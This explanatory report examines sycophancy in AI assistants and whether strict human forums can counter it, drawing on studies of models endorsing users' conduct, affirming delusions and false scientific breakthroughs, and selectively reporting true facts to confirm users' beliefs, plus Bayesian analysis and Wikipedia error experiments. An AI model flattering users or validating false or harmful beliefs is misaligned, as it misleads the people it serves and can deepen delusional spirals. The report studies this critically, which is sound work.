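# Can hostile human forums correct what agreeable AI assistants tell their users?

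## What do agreeable assistants get wrong, and what is a hostile forum?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat programs built on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to write plausible replies to what people type. People use them to write code and look things up, and increasingly to get opinions on whether a theory makes sense, whether a business plan is sound, or who was right in a quarrel. The assistants tend to agree with, praise or side with their users when the facts or the merits do not warrant it, which researchers call sycophancy.

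In the simplest cases of sycophancy, the model agrees with a factual error, such as a user's claim that Nice is the capital of France. Social sycophancy concerns the user's conduct and self-image instead, and it can occur even when the model contradicts the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply literally disagrees with the user, but it also tells them what they were probably hoping to hear, and they can't look up whether it is wrong.

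A common remedy is to take the idea to people who have no reason to be nice about it. Many of them can be found on critical forums, which are online communities where members expect strangers to find fault with what they post. Wikipedia editors delete weak articles, and programmers on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow vote down bad questions. Members of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, pick arguments apart, as do the regulars on physics and mathematics boards. On r/AmITheAsshole, a section of the discussion site Reddit, people describe a personal conflict and strangers decide whether they behaved badly.

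### Where the agreement comes from

Assistants are agreeable largely because of how developers train them after the initial training on text. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people choose the one they prefer. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict those choices. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well with the preference model. This leads the assistant to produce more of what the raters like, and people like hearing that they are right. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) add in *Who's in Charge?* that most of this data records what somebody liked at the moment of reading and contains nothing about how the advice turned out a month later.

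Sharma and three colleagues (two of the four from Anthropic, which makes Claude) also sampled more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with substantial potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average.

In a further test, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out this sort of answer, had a Claude model answer each one 32 times, and used a standard preference model to pick the favourites. This selection did not make flattering answers much more common, however, though it also failed to make them much rarer. Developers now also train assistants on written principles and machine-made examples as well as human ratings, so user approval is best seen as a steady pressure on these systems, not a full explanation of how any one of them behaves.

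### How far the answers lean

The best-known measurement is by Cheng and colleagues, who posted a preprint in October 2025 and published the final paper in *Science* in March 2026. They calculated how often each of 11 models explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, for each of three sets of prompts: 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, and 6,560 statements describing something potentially harmful, such as lying about when a document was sent.

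The headline figure, that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. The Decoder reported it that way, against a human baseline of 39%, but Fortune (2026) repeated the phrase unchanged, and most readers will take it as a relative increase. The raw counts are in the preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title. Human advisers endorsed the user in 39.1% of the answers that took a clear position, while the models ranged from 77.2% to 94.3% and averaged about 87%, a gap of roughly 48 percentage points. The models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. A 49% relative increase would have put them at only about 58%, so the popular phrase understates the finding. Stanford (2026) gives the 49% for the advice questions and the Reddit posts combined, which probably explains the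 one-point difference.

The headline rate excludes answers that took no clear position, which were most of the answers from both people and models. This removed 57% of GPT-5's answers and 86% of those from one small Mistral model. When all answers are counted, most models still endorse users far more than humans do, but that Mistral model and one from Qwen no longer do.

The researchers chose Reddit posts where the top comment said the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable", while the human reply was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins.

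The 51% could reflect either a bias towards the user or poor judgement about quarrels, because the models had to choose one of two labels and choosing at random would have scored 50%. The human rate is 0% only because the researchers selected posts with that verdict, and whether Reddit verdicts are a sound standard is a separate question. Two other results make bias the more likely explanation. The models endorsed 56% of the posters when they could answer freely, and on the advice questions they favoured the user much more than people did, by a human baseline that the researchers had measured.

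The harmful statements had no human comparison. Models endorsed 47% of them on average, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek.

### What the agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined they had written a Reddit post that the community had condemned, and read a reply that sided with either them or the community. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to treat their conduct as either justified or unjustified.

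People who got the agreeable version of the live chat rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things, a drop of roughly 10%. The imagined scenarios produced larger effects. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

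These are intentions, since nobody checked whether any apology reached its recipient. There was also no neutral group, because the researchers had found that people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They compared support with disapproval instead, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of flattery and criticism, and no one can say how much each contributed. At least some of the difference may have come from people accepting criticism, which is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping that critics can undo what assistants do. In one of the experiments, half the participants believed the reply came from another person and half believed it came from an AI. The label made no detectable difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

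People didn't seem to notice the flattery either. About 7% of those who talked to the agreeable chatbot described it as objective or unbiased without being asked, compared with about 8% of those who talked to the critical one. People also preferred the agreeable chatbot, which may make them less likely to seek a harsher opinion.

### Breakthroughs in physics and mathematics

A delusional spiral is more serious than bad advice about a quarrel. It is a long conversation in which a person becomes steadily surer of something false while the chatbot keeps affirming it. Sharma and colleagues looked for such patterns in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they used a tool in which language models rate the conversations, group similar ones and summarize each group, so that no researcher reads the originals.

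One group consists of supposed scientific breakthroughs. Over some 15 to 60 exchanges, users moved from tentative questions to confident claims that they had solved famous problems, then still open, such as the Riemann hypothesis or the unification of gravity with quantum theory. The assistant responded with words like "BREAKTHROUGH" and "GENIUS". It rarely asked for a proof or an experiment, and rarely suggested showing the work to an expert. (The quoted words are illustrative. The tool does not reproduce what anyone actually wrote.)

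Sharma and colleagues rated this group as moderate and reserved the severe rating for cases such as an assistant confirming that intelligence agencies were following the user. Severe distortion of beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If there were 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 daily. The ratings come from imperfect classifiers, and the researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

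In the conversations that distorted users' beliefs, the assistant most often endorsed what the user already thought, and the user then built on that endorsement to make a larger claim. The assistant seldom invented false information. If most of the errors start with the user and the assistant fails to challenge them, a reader who sees the claim without the encouragement that preceded it has a real chance of stopping the error.

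### Have newer models stopped doing this?

Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025, on models that developers have since replaced. In August 2026, Moore, Mock and colleagues published *DelusionEval*, a test of newer models. They took 589 excerpts, most of them about twenty messages long, from the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They gave each model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. Another AI model checked every reply for 16 behaviours, including sycophantic ones, such as telling users that their ideas have grand significance, and delusional ones, such as endorsing a delusion.

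| Source of the replies | Sycophantic behaviour | Delusional behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat logs (mostly GPT-4o) | 62.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 35.5% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 21% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.9% | 12.8% |

Every model looks good compared with the first row, because the researchers picked those stretches for being harmful. Even GPT-4o scores much lower when it answers the same messages again. A fairer comparison is between the rerun of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which shows more than two thirds less delusional behaviour and about two fifths less sycophantic behaviour.

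But progress has been uneven. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Grok 4.20 without step-by-step reasoning still showed delusional behaviour in about 70% of replies. Claude Opus 4.7 was more inclined than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to present itself as a friend or partner. A model that flatters less can also be less safe in other ways. Qwen3.5-9B flattered the least, but it discouraged users from violence or self-harm in only 5% of the relevant cases, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4.

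Adding 100 earlier messages to a conversation raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points but had no clear effect on sycophancy. Real delusional spirals often run to hundreds of messages, so twenty-message tests probably miss some of the problem.

Moore and colleagues' results also may not carry over to the consumer apps, because they queried the models through the interface for software developers, which leaves out the apps' memory and hidden instructions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes using 56 conversations with a simulated user. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the developer interface as in the ChatGPT app, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less. Tests through the developer interface can therefore overstate or understate how badly a model behaves in the app. In the app, GPT-5 showed about a third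 as much bad behaviour as GPT-4o, but it still praised users and rarely pushed back.

The newest models in *DelusionEval* are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three now have successors. Newer models have not reliably been better than older ones, so we can't assume the successors have fixed the problem. It would also be wrong to judge them by GPT-4o, which supplied most of the worst transcripts.

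### How a critical forum works

On most critical forums, someone posts a claim, a question or a story, and other members reply in comments. Posters and commenters usually use pseudonyms. On many sites, readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the totals determine what later readers see first. Moderators, most of them volunteers, can remove a post, lock it or ban its author.

The outcome is a verdict, which is the judgement a forum gives through comments, votes or a moderator's decision. On r/AmITheAsshole the verdict is a label, and Cheng and colleagues used the one in the top comment. On Stack Overflow it may be a negative score or a closed question, and on Wikipedia it may be a deleted paragraph with a terse reason.

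Unlike an assistant, forum members have not seen the long conversation that led to the idea, have not been trained to please the author, and lose nothing if the author leaves annoyed. Pseudonyms make it easier to be blunt, but they also hide expertise, so an author often cannot tell whether a dismissive comment comes from a professor or a teenager. Members do want approval from each other, and a comment that amuses the regulars can collect votes whether or not it is right.

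### Rude, strict or opposed

People who recommend hostile forums seldom say what they mean by "hostile". The word can mean that a forum's members are rude, that they apply strict standards, or that their outlook is opposed to the poster's. A forum can have any one of these traits without the others.

Two of the human replies in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues show the difference between strict and rude. The answer about rubbish in the park tells the poster that they were wrong and explains why, adding that bins attract vermin. The poster can check those reasons and argue with them. Another reply, to someone who had described a flirtation with a much younger colleague, reads in part, "You're not just selfish. You're deluded." The verdict may well be fair, but the insult adds nothing that the poster could examine, and some posters will stop reading there.

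A strict forum accepts only work that meets a high standard, such as a proof with no gaps, a citation for each claim, or code that other people can run. It can do this politely, as many journal referees and online mathematicians do. An opposed forum disagrees with the author before reading the argument, as when someone takes a case for nuclear power to a group of anti-nuclear campaigners. Opponents have a strong motive to find the weak step and are unlikely to share the author's blind spots, but they would also object to a sound argument.

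A "hostile" forum can be strict, rude or opposed to the author, and these have different effects. Strictness affects whether the forum catches errors, while rudeness mostly affects whether the author listens. Opposition can make a review more rigorous, or it can decide the result in advance.

### The proposal and the obvious objection

The bluntest version of the proposal is that someone who has spent weeks hearing from a chatbot that their ideas are brilliant should stop talking to chatbots and find people who will say when an idea is stupid. The praise took the chatbot no effort, and it would have praised any idea. People get bored, object and ask awkward questions, and the user has been missing this resistance.

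One objection is that people are not very good at judging ideas either. Most have little practice in giving feedback. They are less positive than an assistant on average, but that doesn't make them right. They dismiss many good ideas and praise many bad ones, so their reactions may barely correlate with quality. They are also harder to question, because a stranger who has written "this is nonsense" has usually moved on, whereas an assistant will explain its reasoning as often as the user asks. On this view, discussion of any kind is a weak filter, and the author eventually has to test the idea in practice.

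A milder remedy is to keep using the assistant but instruct it to be sceptical and criticise freely. That may suit a user who is merely tired of compliments. It seems less suitable for someone already deep in a spiral, because that person still chooses the instructions, steers the conversation and decides when the criticism has gone far enough. For them, some distance from the assistant seems the safer first step, even if the people they turn to are mediocre critics.

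No controlled study appears to have followed anyone from an assistant's praise through a forum's verdict to a changed belief. The disagreement depends on a narrower question that can be examined, which is whether a forum's harshness depends on the quality of what people post. If a forum rejects everything, its verdicts are no more useful to an author than praise from an assistant that praises everything, because neither helps the author distinguish good work from bad.

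## When does a harsh verdict tell you anything?

Criticism from a forum is evidence against an idea only if bad ideas receive it more often than good ones. How strong the evidence is depends on how much more often they receive it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, makes it possible to calculate what a verdict is worth. The easiest version uses odds. If 5 ideas in every 100 are good, the odds that an idea picked at random is bad are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. A verdict changes those odds as follows:

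*odds that the idea is bad after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the share of bad ideas that get the verdict, divided by the share of good ideas that get it. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds that the idea is bad, a ratio below 1 counts in the idea's favour, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains, people who disagree about how likely a claim was at first can still agree on how strongly a piece of evidence bears on it. For example, an author may think her theory is probably right, while a physicist thinks such theories almost never are. They will disagree even after reading the same comment, but they can agree on the factor by which it should change their odds.

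A harsher forum does not necessarily have a higher ratio. One that criticises 90% of bad ideas and 30% of good ones has a ratio of 3, and so does a milder one that criticises 60% and 20%. *Introduction to Bayes' rule odds form*, a tutorial on the AI Alignment Forum, makes the same comparison with medical tests. But the harsher forum's approval is stronger evidence that an idea is good. Good ideas are seven times as likely as bad ones to get its approval, and only twice as likely to get the milder forum's.

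For the same reason, we can't tell from the endorsement rates Cheng and colleagues measured whether people or AI models are better judges. The rates show how often each approves, but not whether they approve of the right things.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Imagine 10,000 ideas, of which 500 are good. An agreeable assistant praises 99% of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones. A strict forum criticises 70% of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones.

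| Verdict | Good ideas | Bad ideas | Chance that an idea with this verdict is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant praises | 495 | 9,025 | 5.2% |
| Assistant criticises | 5 | 475 | 1.0% |
| Forum criticises | 350 | 9,025 | 3.7% |
| Forum approves | 150 | 475 | 24% |

Before any verdict, each idea had a 5% chance of being good. Praise from the assistant barely changes that, raising it to 5.2%. Criticism from the forum lowers it to 3.7%, which is a larger change but still smaller than an author might expect, because the forum criticises nearly everything, including most of the good ideas.

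Unusual verdicts are much more informative. If even the assistant objects, the chance that the idea is good drops to about 1%. If the forum approves, the chance rises almost fivefold, to 24%. The idea is still more likely to be bad than good, but it is now worth examining closely.

The assistant criticises only about 5% of all the ideas and the forum approves only about 6%, so most authors will get warm praise from one and a rejection from the other, and learn little from either. A harsher forum would make this worse. If it criticised 95% of good ideas and 99% of bad ones, its criticism would be as uninformative as the assistant's praise.

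The example also shows a problem with telling an assistant to be brutal. The assistant's criticism was informative because it criticized so rarely. An assistant asked for objections will presumably find some for good ideas too, so the user can no longer treat them as a warning sign. The objections may still be useful, but the user has to judge each one on its merits.

### Why a biased adviser can be useful

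Political scientists have studied a similar problem. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), Randall Calvert found that a rational decision maker whose advisers may be wrong can benefit from seeking biased advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy. If an adviser who usually supports a kind of policy opposes it, the leader gets a warning that a neutral adviser could not have given. For example, a hypothetical general who has always favoured intervention but now advises against it has probably seen something serious.

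A harsh verdict tells an author very little when the forum's members already oppose the author's outlook. Anti-nuclear campaigners, for example, will probably reject any case for nuclear power, but if they concede that one of its safety calculations is right, the author can be fairly confident about that calculation.

But Calvert's argument also shows that, under some reasonable conditions, a rational person should choose sources that lean towards what they already believe, even if those sources are no cheaper or more pleasant to consult. The invented numbers above show how this can happen. Suppose an author is 80% sure that her idea is good and will drop it if her confidence falls below 50%. Criticism from the strict forum would lower her confidence only to 75%, and approval would raise it, so she would carry on whatever the forum decided. Criticism from the agreeable assistant would lower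 it to 44%, and she would stop.

But the assistant would criticise her less than 2% of the time, so she would rarely get the criticism that could change her mind. The forum would object three times out of four, without changing what she does. A bare thumbs-down from a strict forum is therefore most useful to an author who already has doubts. A confident author needs something stronger, and people coming out of long conversations with chatbots are often very confident.

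### How a rational user can spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of how such confidence develops. They wanted to know whether a perfectly rational simulated user, who follows Bayes' rule exactly and has no desire for flattery, could still become nearly certain of something false.

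The user is trying to decide between two claims, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. She starts at 50% for each, and the first is true. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts, such as two news headlines. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing away from it. The chatbot doesn't know which claim is true.
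3. The chatbot reports one fact. With a probability called the sycophancy rate, it gives whatever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and makes something up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief. She assumes that the chatbot chose the fact at random and reported it truthfully, so she counts it as evidence of strength 3 to 2 for the claim it supports.

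The chatbot has no plan to convince her of anything. It only agrees with whatever she said last.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each of 11 sycophancy rates, from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an honest chatbot, although a run of misleading facts could occasionally cause it. It happened significantly more often at a sycophancy rate of 0.1, and kept rising to half of all conversations at a rate of 1. At that rate, the chatbot only repeated the user's own opinion back to her, so she became certain of whichever claim she happened to voice first, which was the false one half the time.

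To check whether agreement, and not just made-up facts, caused the spirals, the researchers also tested a chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but fewer at every rate above zero. Random falsehoods partly cancel out, but falsehoods chosen to match the user's opinion make her more likely to repeat it, and the chatbot then supports it again.

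Real assistants are hard to place on this scale. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate the sycophancy rate at 50% to 70%, based on a benchmark by Fanous and colleagues that tested whether models changed their answers when users objected. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that the models in that benchmark behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. The simulation shows that a spiral can happen to someone who reasons well, but it doesn't measure how many real users will have one.

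### Why truthful chatbots and warned users are not enough

As a possible fix, Chandra and colleagues tested a chatbot that could report only true facts but could still choose which ones. It caused fewer spirals than a chatbot that could make things up, but spirals still became more common as the sycophancy rate rose.

Suppose a user says that vaccines are dangerous. Under the model's settings, an honest chatbot will report a fact that supports her 40% of the time. A chatbot that always looks for support can report one whenever at least one of its two facts supports her, which happens 64% of the time. Everything it tells her is true, but she still hears more evidence for the false claim than for the true one. A chatbot that cites a real source for every statement could mislead her in the same way.

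The other obvious fix is to warn the user. In this version she knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often, so she estimates the rate from its replies while also judging which claim is true. She does far better. When the chatbot flatters her almost constantly, she notices, stops believing it and stays near 50%. She is most at risk from moderate sycophancy, because the chatbot is then useful often enough to seem worth listening to. When the chatbot can make things up, she still spirals significantly more often at sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5 than she does with an honest chatbot.

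Combining the two fixes did not solve the problem either. The warned user still spiraled less often than an unwarned one, but a chatbot limited to true facts misled her more often than one that could make things up. The researchers suspect that selective truths leave fewer signs for her to detect. They also mention two real people, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral.

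With 10,000 conversations at each setting, even a tiny increase will be statistically significant, so the size of these effects matters too. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the fixes sometimes left only a small increase over the honest chatbot, but reply that even a small increase affects many people when a product has a billion users. That is a good reason for developers to reduce sycophancy itself. For an individual user, truthful answers and a warning still look well worth having.

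### Is an opponent better than a flatterer?

Batista and Griffiths studied the same problem with real people. In their theory, a user tells a chatbot her hypothesis and gets back examples chosen to fit it. If she treats them as a fair sample of the world, she becomes more confident in the hypothesis, whether or not it is right. Averaged over many such users, though, the probability given to each hypothesis does not change, so the group learns nothing even though each user feels she is making progress.

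They tested this with 557 people and a guessing game. Each participant saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was simply that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds they told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were, and received another set of numbers that followed the rule. The chatbot, GPT-5.1, had different instructions for different groups:

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule |
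|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the participant's guess | 29.5% |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| No instruction, except to be enthusiastic and validating | 11.8% |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% |
| No special instruction | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses, and it raised their confidence about as much. Someone who guessed "numbers going up by two" might next see 8, 10, 12 and conclude they were right.

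People whose chatbot gave examples chosen to contradict their guess found the rule about half as often as people whose chatbot ignored their guess. They did slightly better than people who used the ordinary chatbot, but not significantly better than people whose chatbot agreed with them. This may be because an example chosen to rule out one guess leaves many similar guesses possible. If a participant guessed "going up by two", for example, the contradicting chatbot might offer 2, 8, 14, and the participant could switch to "going up by equal steps". Random even numbers rule out many such guesses at once.

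This was a five-minute puzzle in which every example was true, whereas people on forums contradict each other with reasons as well as examples. Still, the result suggests that someone who doesn't care what the author thinks can be more useful than someone determined to prove the author wrong.

### Getting back from 99%

The user in Chandra and colleagues' model talks only to the chatbot. The calculations below add outside critics, which is this report's extension of the model and not part of the paper.

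Suppose the user is 99% sure of the false claim, which is odds of 99 to 1. She leaves the chatbot for a forum where people honestly report facts of the same quality as before. Each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. To get back to even odds, she needs 12 more reports for the truth than against it, because 1.5 to the 11th power is about 86 and to the 12th is about 130. Two in five honest reports point the wrong way, so five reports produce an average surplus of only one for the truth. She therefore needs about 60 reports, and about 24 of them will seem to support her mistake.

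It is harder still if she keeps talking to the chatbot. Suppose she reads one honest report for every reply from a chatbot that can make things up. While she remains nearly certain, she moves further from the truth on average if the chatbot's sycophancy rate is above about one third. If the chatbot can state only true facts, the threshold is about five sixths. This supports the advice to take a break from the assistant, at least for users who don't realise that it is flattering them.

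Now suppose one critic shows her that her proof implies 4 equals 5, and she can check the steps herself. If she is 1,000 times as likely to find an error this decisive in a false theory as in a true one, her confidence falls from 99% to about 9%. That one comment lowers her confidence more than 60 vague ones would, so the reasons critics give matter much more than how many critics there are.

Who the critic is also matters less when they give good reasons. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, compares a famous geologist with a teenage delinquent. If each only asserts something about rocks, it makes sense to believe the geologist. If both give full technical arguments and their references check out, the geologist has only a small advantage, mainly because an expert is more likely to know of contrary evidence. An anonymous commenter can therefore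 correct a proof by pointing to the faulty line, even without academic credentials.

As Yudkowsky says, this only works if the reader can follow the argument. The figure of 1,000 to 1 holds only if the user almost never mistakes a bad refutation for a good one. If she would accept a bogus refutation of a true theory one time in ten, even a perfect refutation of a false theory gives her evidence of no more than 10 to 1 against it, and her confidence falls only to 91%. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that popular cranks benefit from audiences who overestimate how much they understand. A user who has spent weeks learning physics from a chatbot may well do the same. The most useful criticism for her is something she can check without much training, such as a failed prediction, a program that doesn't run or a simple counterexample.

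### Why ten critics can count as one

If several people reach the same verdict independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. In the invented example, one criticism from the strict forum had a ratio of about 1.36. If ten members judged the idea without influencing one another and all criticized it, the combined ratio would be about 21, and the chance that the idea is good would fall from 5% to 0.25%.

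But suppose nine of them read the first comment and repeat it. They would have done so whether the idea was good or bad, so each of those nine comments has a ratio of 1. The ten criticisms together are only as much evidence as the first one, and the chance that the idea is good is still 3.7%.

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at three classmates' papers. Two give the same answer and the third differs, so the majority answer looks better until the student remembers seeing one of the two copy from the other. On Barnett's account, a second opinion adds nothing if anyone who knew the first could have predicted the second with certainty.

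The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that the copier may have checked the answer first, or at least considered whether the classmate was any good at logic, in which case the copied answer does add evidence. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, likewise argues that opinions do not always have to be independent to count. On a forum, "I checked this and the first commenter is right" is therefore stronger evidence than a reply that only says "this". The author needs to know whether the later commenter would have spoken up if the first had been wrong.

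People can also make the same mistake without copying each other. In another of Barnett's examples, one person judges the sex of a chicken by how it moves its head, while millions of others judge it by how it struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time. If the one person says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should still consider the two answers about equally likely, because the millions all use one method and will be wrong about the same chickens. A forum whose regulars dismiss any physics post without equations is in a similar position, and so are several AI models if they learnt the same errors.

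Later verdicts can become worthless even when people aren't lazy. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review of the economics research, describes people who choose one after another and can see what earlier people chose but not why. Ann has a private reason to accept, so she does. Bob has one too, and he also accepts. Carol sees two acceptances and reasons that they outweigh any doubts of her own, so she accepts regardless of her private information. Everyone after Carol is in the same position, so their choices add no new information. Economists call this an information cascade.

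Forum voters who can see the current count may copy earlier votes. Suppose each voter's own judgement is right 60% of the time, and voters follow it unless one side is at least two votes ahead, in which case they vote with that side. The vote will then settle on the wrong side about 31% of the time, no matter how many people join in. If 101 people with the same ability voted without seeing each other's votes, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. How much real voters follow each other has to be measured, but an author can't assume that 100 downvotes are 100 independent opinions. Comments that give reasons are less vulnerable to copying, because later readers can see what the earlier ones knew.

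### What if the user doesn't trust the critics?

All these calculations assume that the user knows how reliable her critics are, but on a pseudonymous forum she usually doesn't. *Knowledge through social networks* says that people who know nothing about a source can assume it is moderately reliable or judge it by how plausible its claims seem. The second approach is reasonable in everyday life, where someone who makes a series of absurd statements is probably a poor source. But it works badly for someone whose idea of what is plausible has been shaped by a chatbot.

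In another invented example, a user is 99% sure that her theory is right, and a stranger on a forum calls it wrong. She thinks the stranger is equally likely to be a good judge, who would criticise 95% of bad theories and 5% of good ones, or a heckler, who criticises everything. If she were certain that the stranger was a good judge, her confidence in the theory would drop to 84%. Because she isn't, correctly applying Bayes' rule lowers it only to about 98%. The probability she gives to the stranger being a good judge falls from 50% to less than 6%, so she concludes that the stranger is very probably a heckler.

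Henderson and Gebharter's *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* shows that two people who start with different levels of trust can also move further apart after seeing the same evidence, even if neither interprets it in a self-serving way.

Criticism can even backfire. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* reports experiments in which people became less inclined to believe a claim when it came from an unreliable source. They also rated sources as more reliable for telling them what they expected to hear. A user who thinks a forum's members are jealous or closed-minded might therefore treat their rejection as evidence for the theory, and trust the assistant more each time it agrees with her.

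Rudeness probably makes this worse, since she would expect a heckler to insult her. A critic needs much less of her trust if they first get some things right that she can check, or if they point to an error she can reproduce herself.

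## How well do open communities find and fix errors?

Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, argues that criticism improves what a community knows only if the community meets four conditions, which Rolin (2021) lists. Critics need publicly recognised venues, other members have to respond to the criticism, and everyone needs shared standards for what counts as a good objection. The fourth condition is "tempered equality of intellectual authority", which means that members consider an objection whoever makes it, though they may still give more weight to people who know the subject.

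Lee and Schunn explain that on this view objectivity belongs to communities and their procedures, not to individual members. A forum of amateurs could therefore correct errors well even if most of its members were mediocre judges.

Members of almost every critical forum can object to a post by replying under it. Forums differ more in whether anyone looks at the error and whether an objection changes anything. The best tests of whether anyone looks come from Wikipedia, where several researchers knew which statements were false because they had written them themselves.

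### False statements planted in Wikipedia

In 2004 Alexander Halavais, who then taught at the State University of New York at Buffalo, put errors into Wikipedia to see how long they would last. He made 13 changes to 13 articles, some obvious and some subtle, according to CommerceNet, a technology industry group. One falsely said that the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for film editing. He expected the obscure errors to survive for some time, but volunteers removed all 13 within three hours and told him off for making things up, Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) reports.

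Halavais made the edits under a pseudonym, however, and Wikipedia lists every edit an account has made. An editor who caught one error could have found the other 12 from that list, without knowing anything about film awards. The experiment therefore shows only that someone found at least one error without using the list.

The philosopher P. D. Magnus tried to make his false edits harder to trace. In November and December 2007, he added invented claims, which he called "fibs", to Wikipedia articles about philosophers and checked what had happened to them after 48 hours (Magnus, 2008, *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia*). His fibs included claims that Gilbert Ryle bought a small farm after retiring and that Hegel ran naked through a foyer while chanting the Lord's Prayer in Latin.

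*Fibs in Wikipedia* (Magnus) gives raw data for each article, covering 36 fibs. Editors removed 15 of them (42%) within 48 hours, marked three more as needing a citation, and left the other 18 alone. The median response took 2 hours and 15 minutes, according to *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008), and about twice that for less prominent philosophers. Only one response came on the second day, so a fib that nobody caught on the first day was very likely to survive the second.

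Even 42% overstates how often an editor recognised a false statement. Three editors made at least nine of the 15 removals, mostly by finding one false claim and then undoing other changes from the same IP address. One of them removed a claim about John Stuart Mill's mistresses after nine minutes. Magnus waited an hour and a half, then added a claim that Mill had an affair with a chambermaid, and the same editor removed that too.

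Luck also played a part. A fib about David Hume wrestling with local sportsmen had stood for nearly 52 hours when a vandal filled part of the article with sexual nonsense. The editor who removed the vandalism also noticed the wrestling claim and asked for a citation.

Magnus repeated the experiment about 15 years later and reported "surprisingly similar results", even though both Wikipedia and its community had changed (Magnus, 2023, *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*).

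### What a removal says about truth

These tests cannot give a likelihood ratio, because neither Halavais nor Magnus planted any true statements. Editors might remove true but unsourced additions just as often as false ones.

The editors' stated reasons suggest this concern is real. The editor who removed a fib about Michel Foucault's paintings sent a standard warning about adding material without a reliable source. Another called a fib about Martin Heidegger "undue weight to trivial assertion". Both objections would apply just as well to a true statement that lacked a source or didn't matter much.

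But demanding a source can still help an editor who knows nothing about Foucault catch invented claims, because an author who was right can provide one and an author who made something up will usually struggle to. Longino's condition of shared standards matters here because everyone on Wikipedia knows, or can look up, what would settle the dispute.

An author should not take a quick deletion from Wikipedia as a refutation, because the editor may have rejected the claim for its form without considering whether it was true.

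### Hoaxes that last for years

Studies that plant errors use small numbers of them. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied a much larger set: all 21,218 English Wikipedia articles that editors had checked after creation, later flagged as hoaxes, and deleted after a discussion. These were whole articles about things that did not exist, such as an invented language from an island in California.

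Volunteers on Wikipedia patrol new articles as they appear. They look at 80% of them within an hour of creation and 95% within a day. Kumar and colleagues measured how long a hoax lasted after that first look:

| Time since the first check | Hoaxes flagged by then |
|---|---|
| One hour | 90% |
| One day | 92% |
| One week | 94% |
| One month | 96% |
| One year | about 99% |

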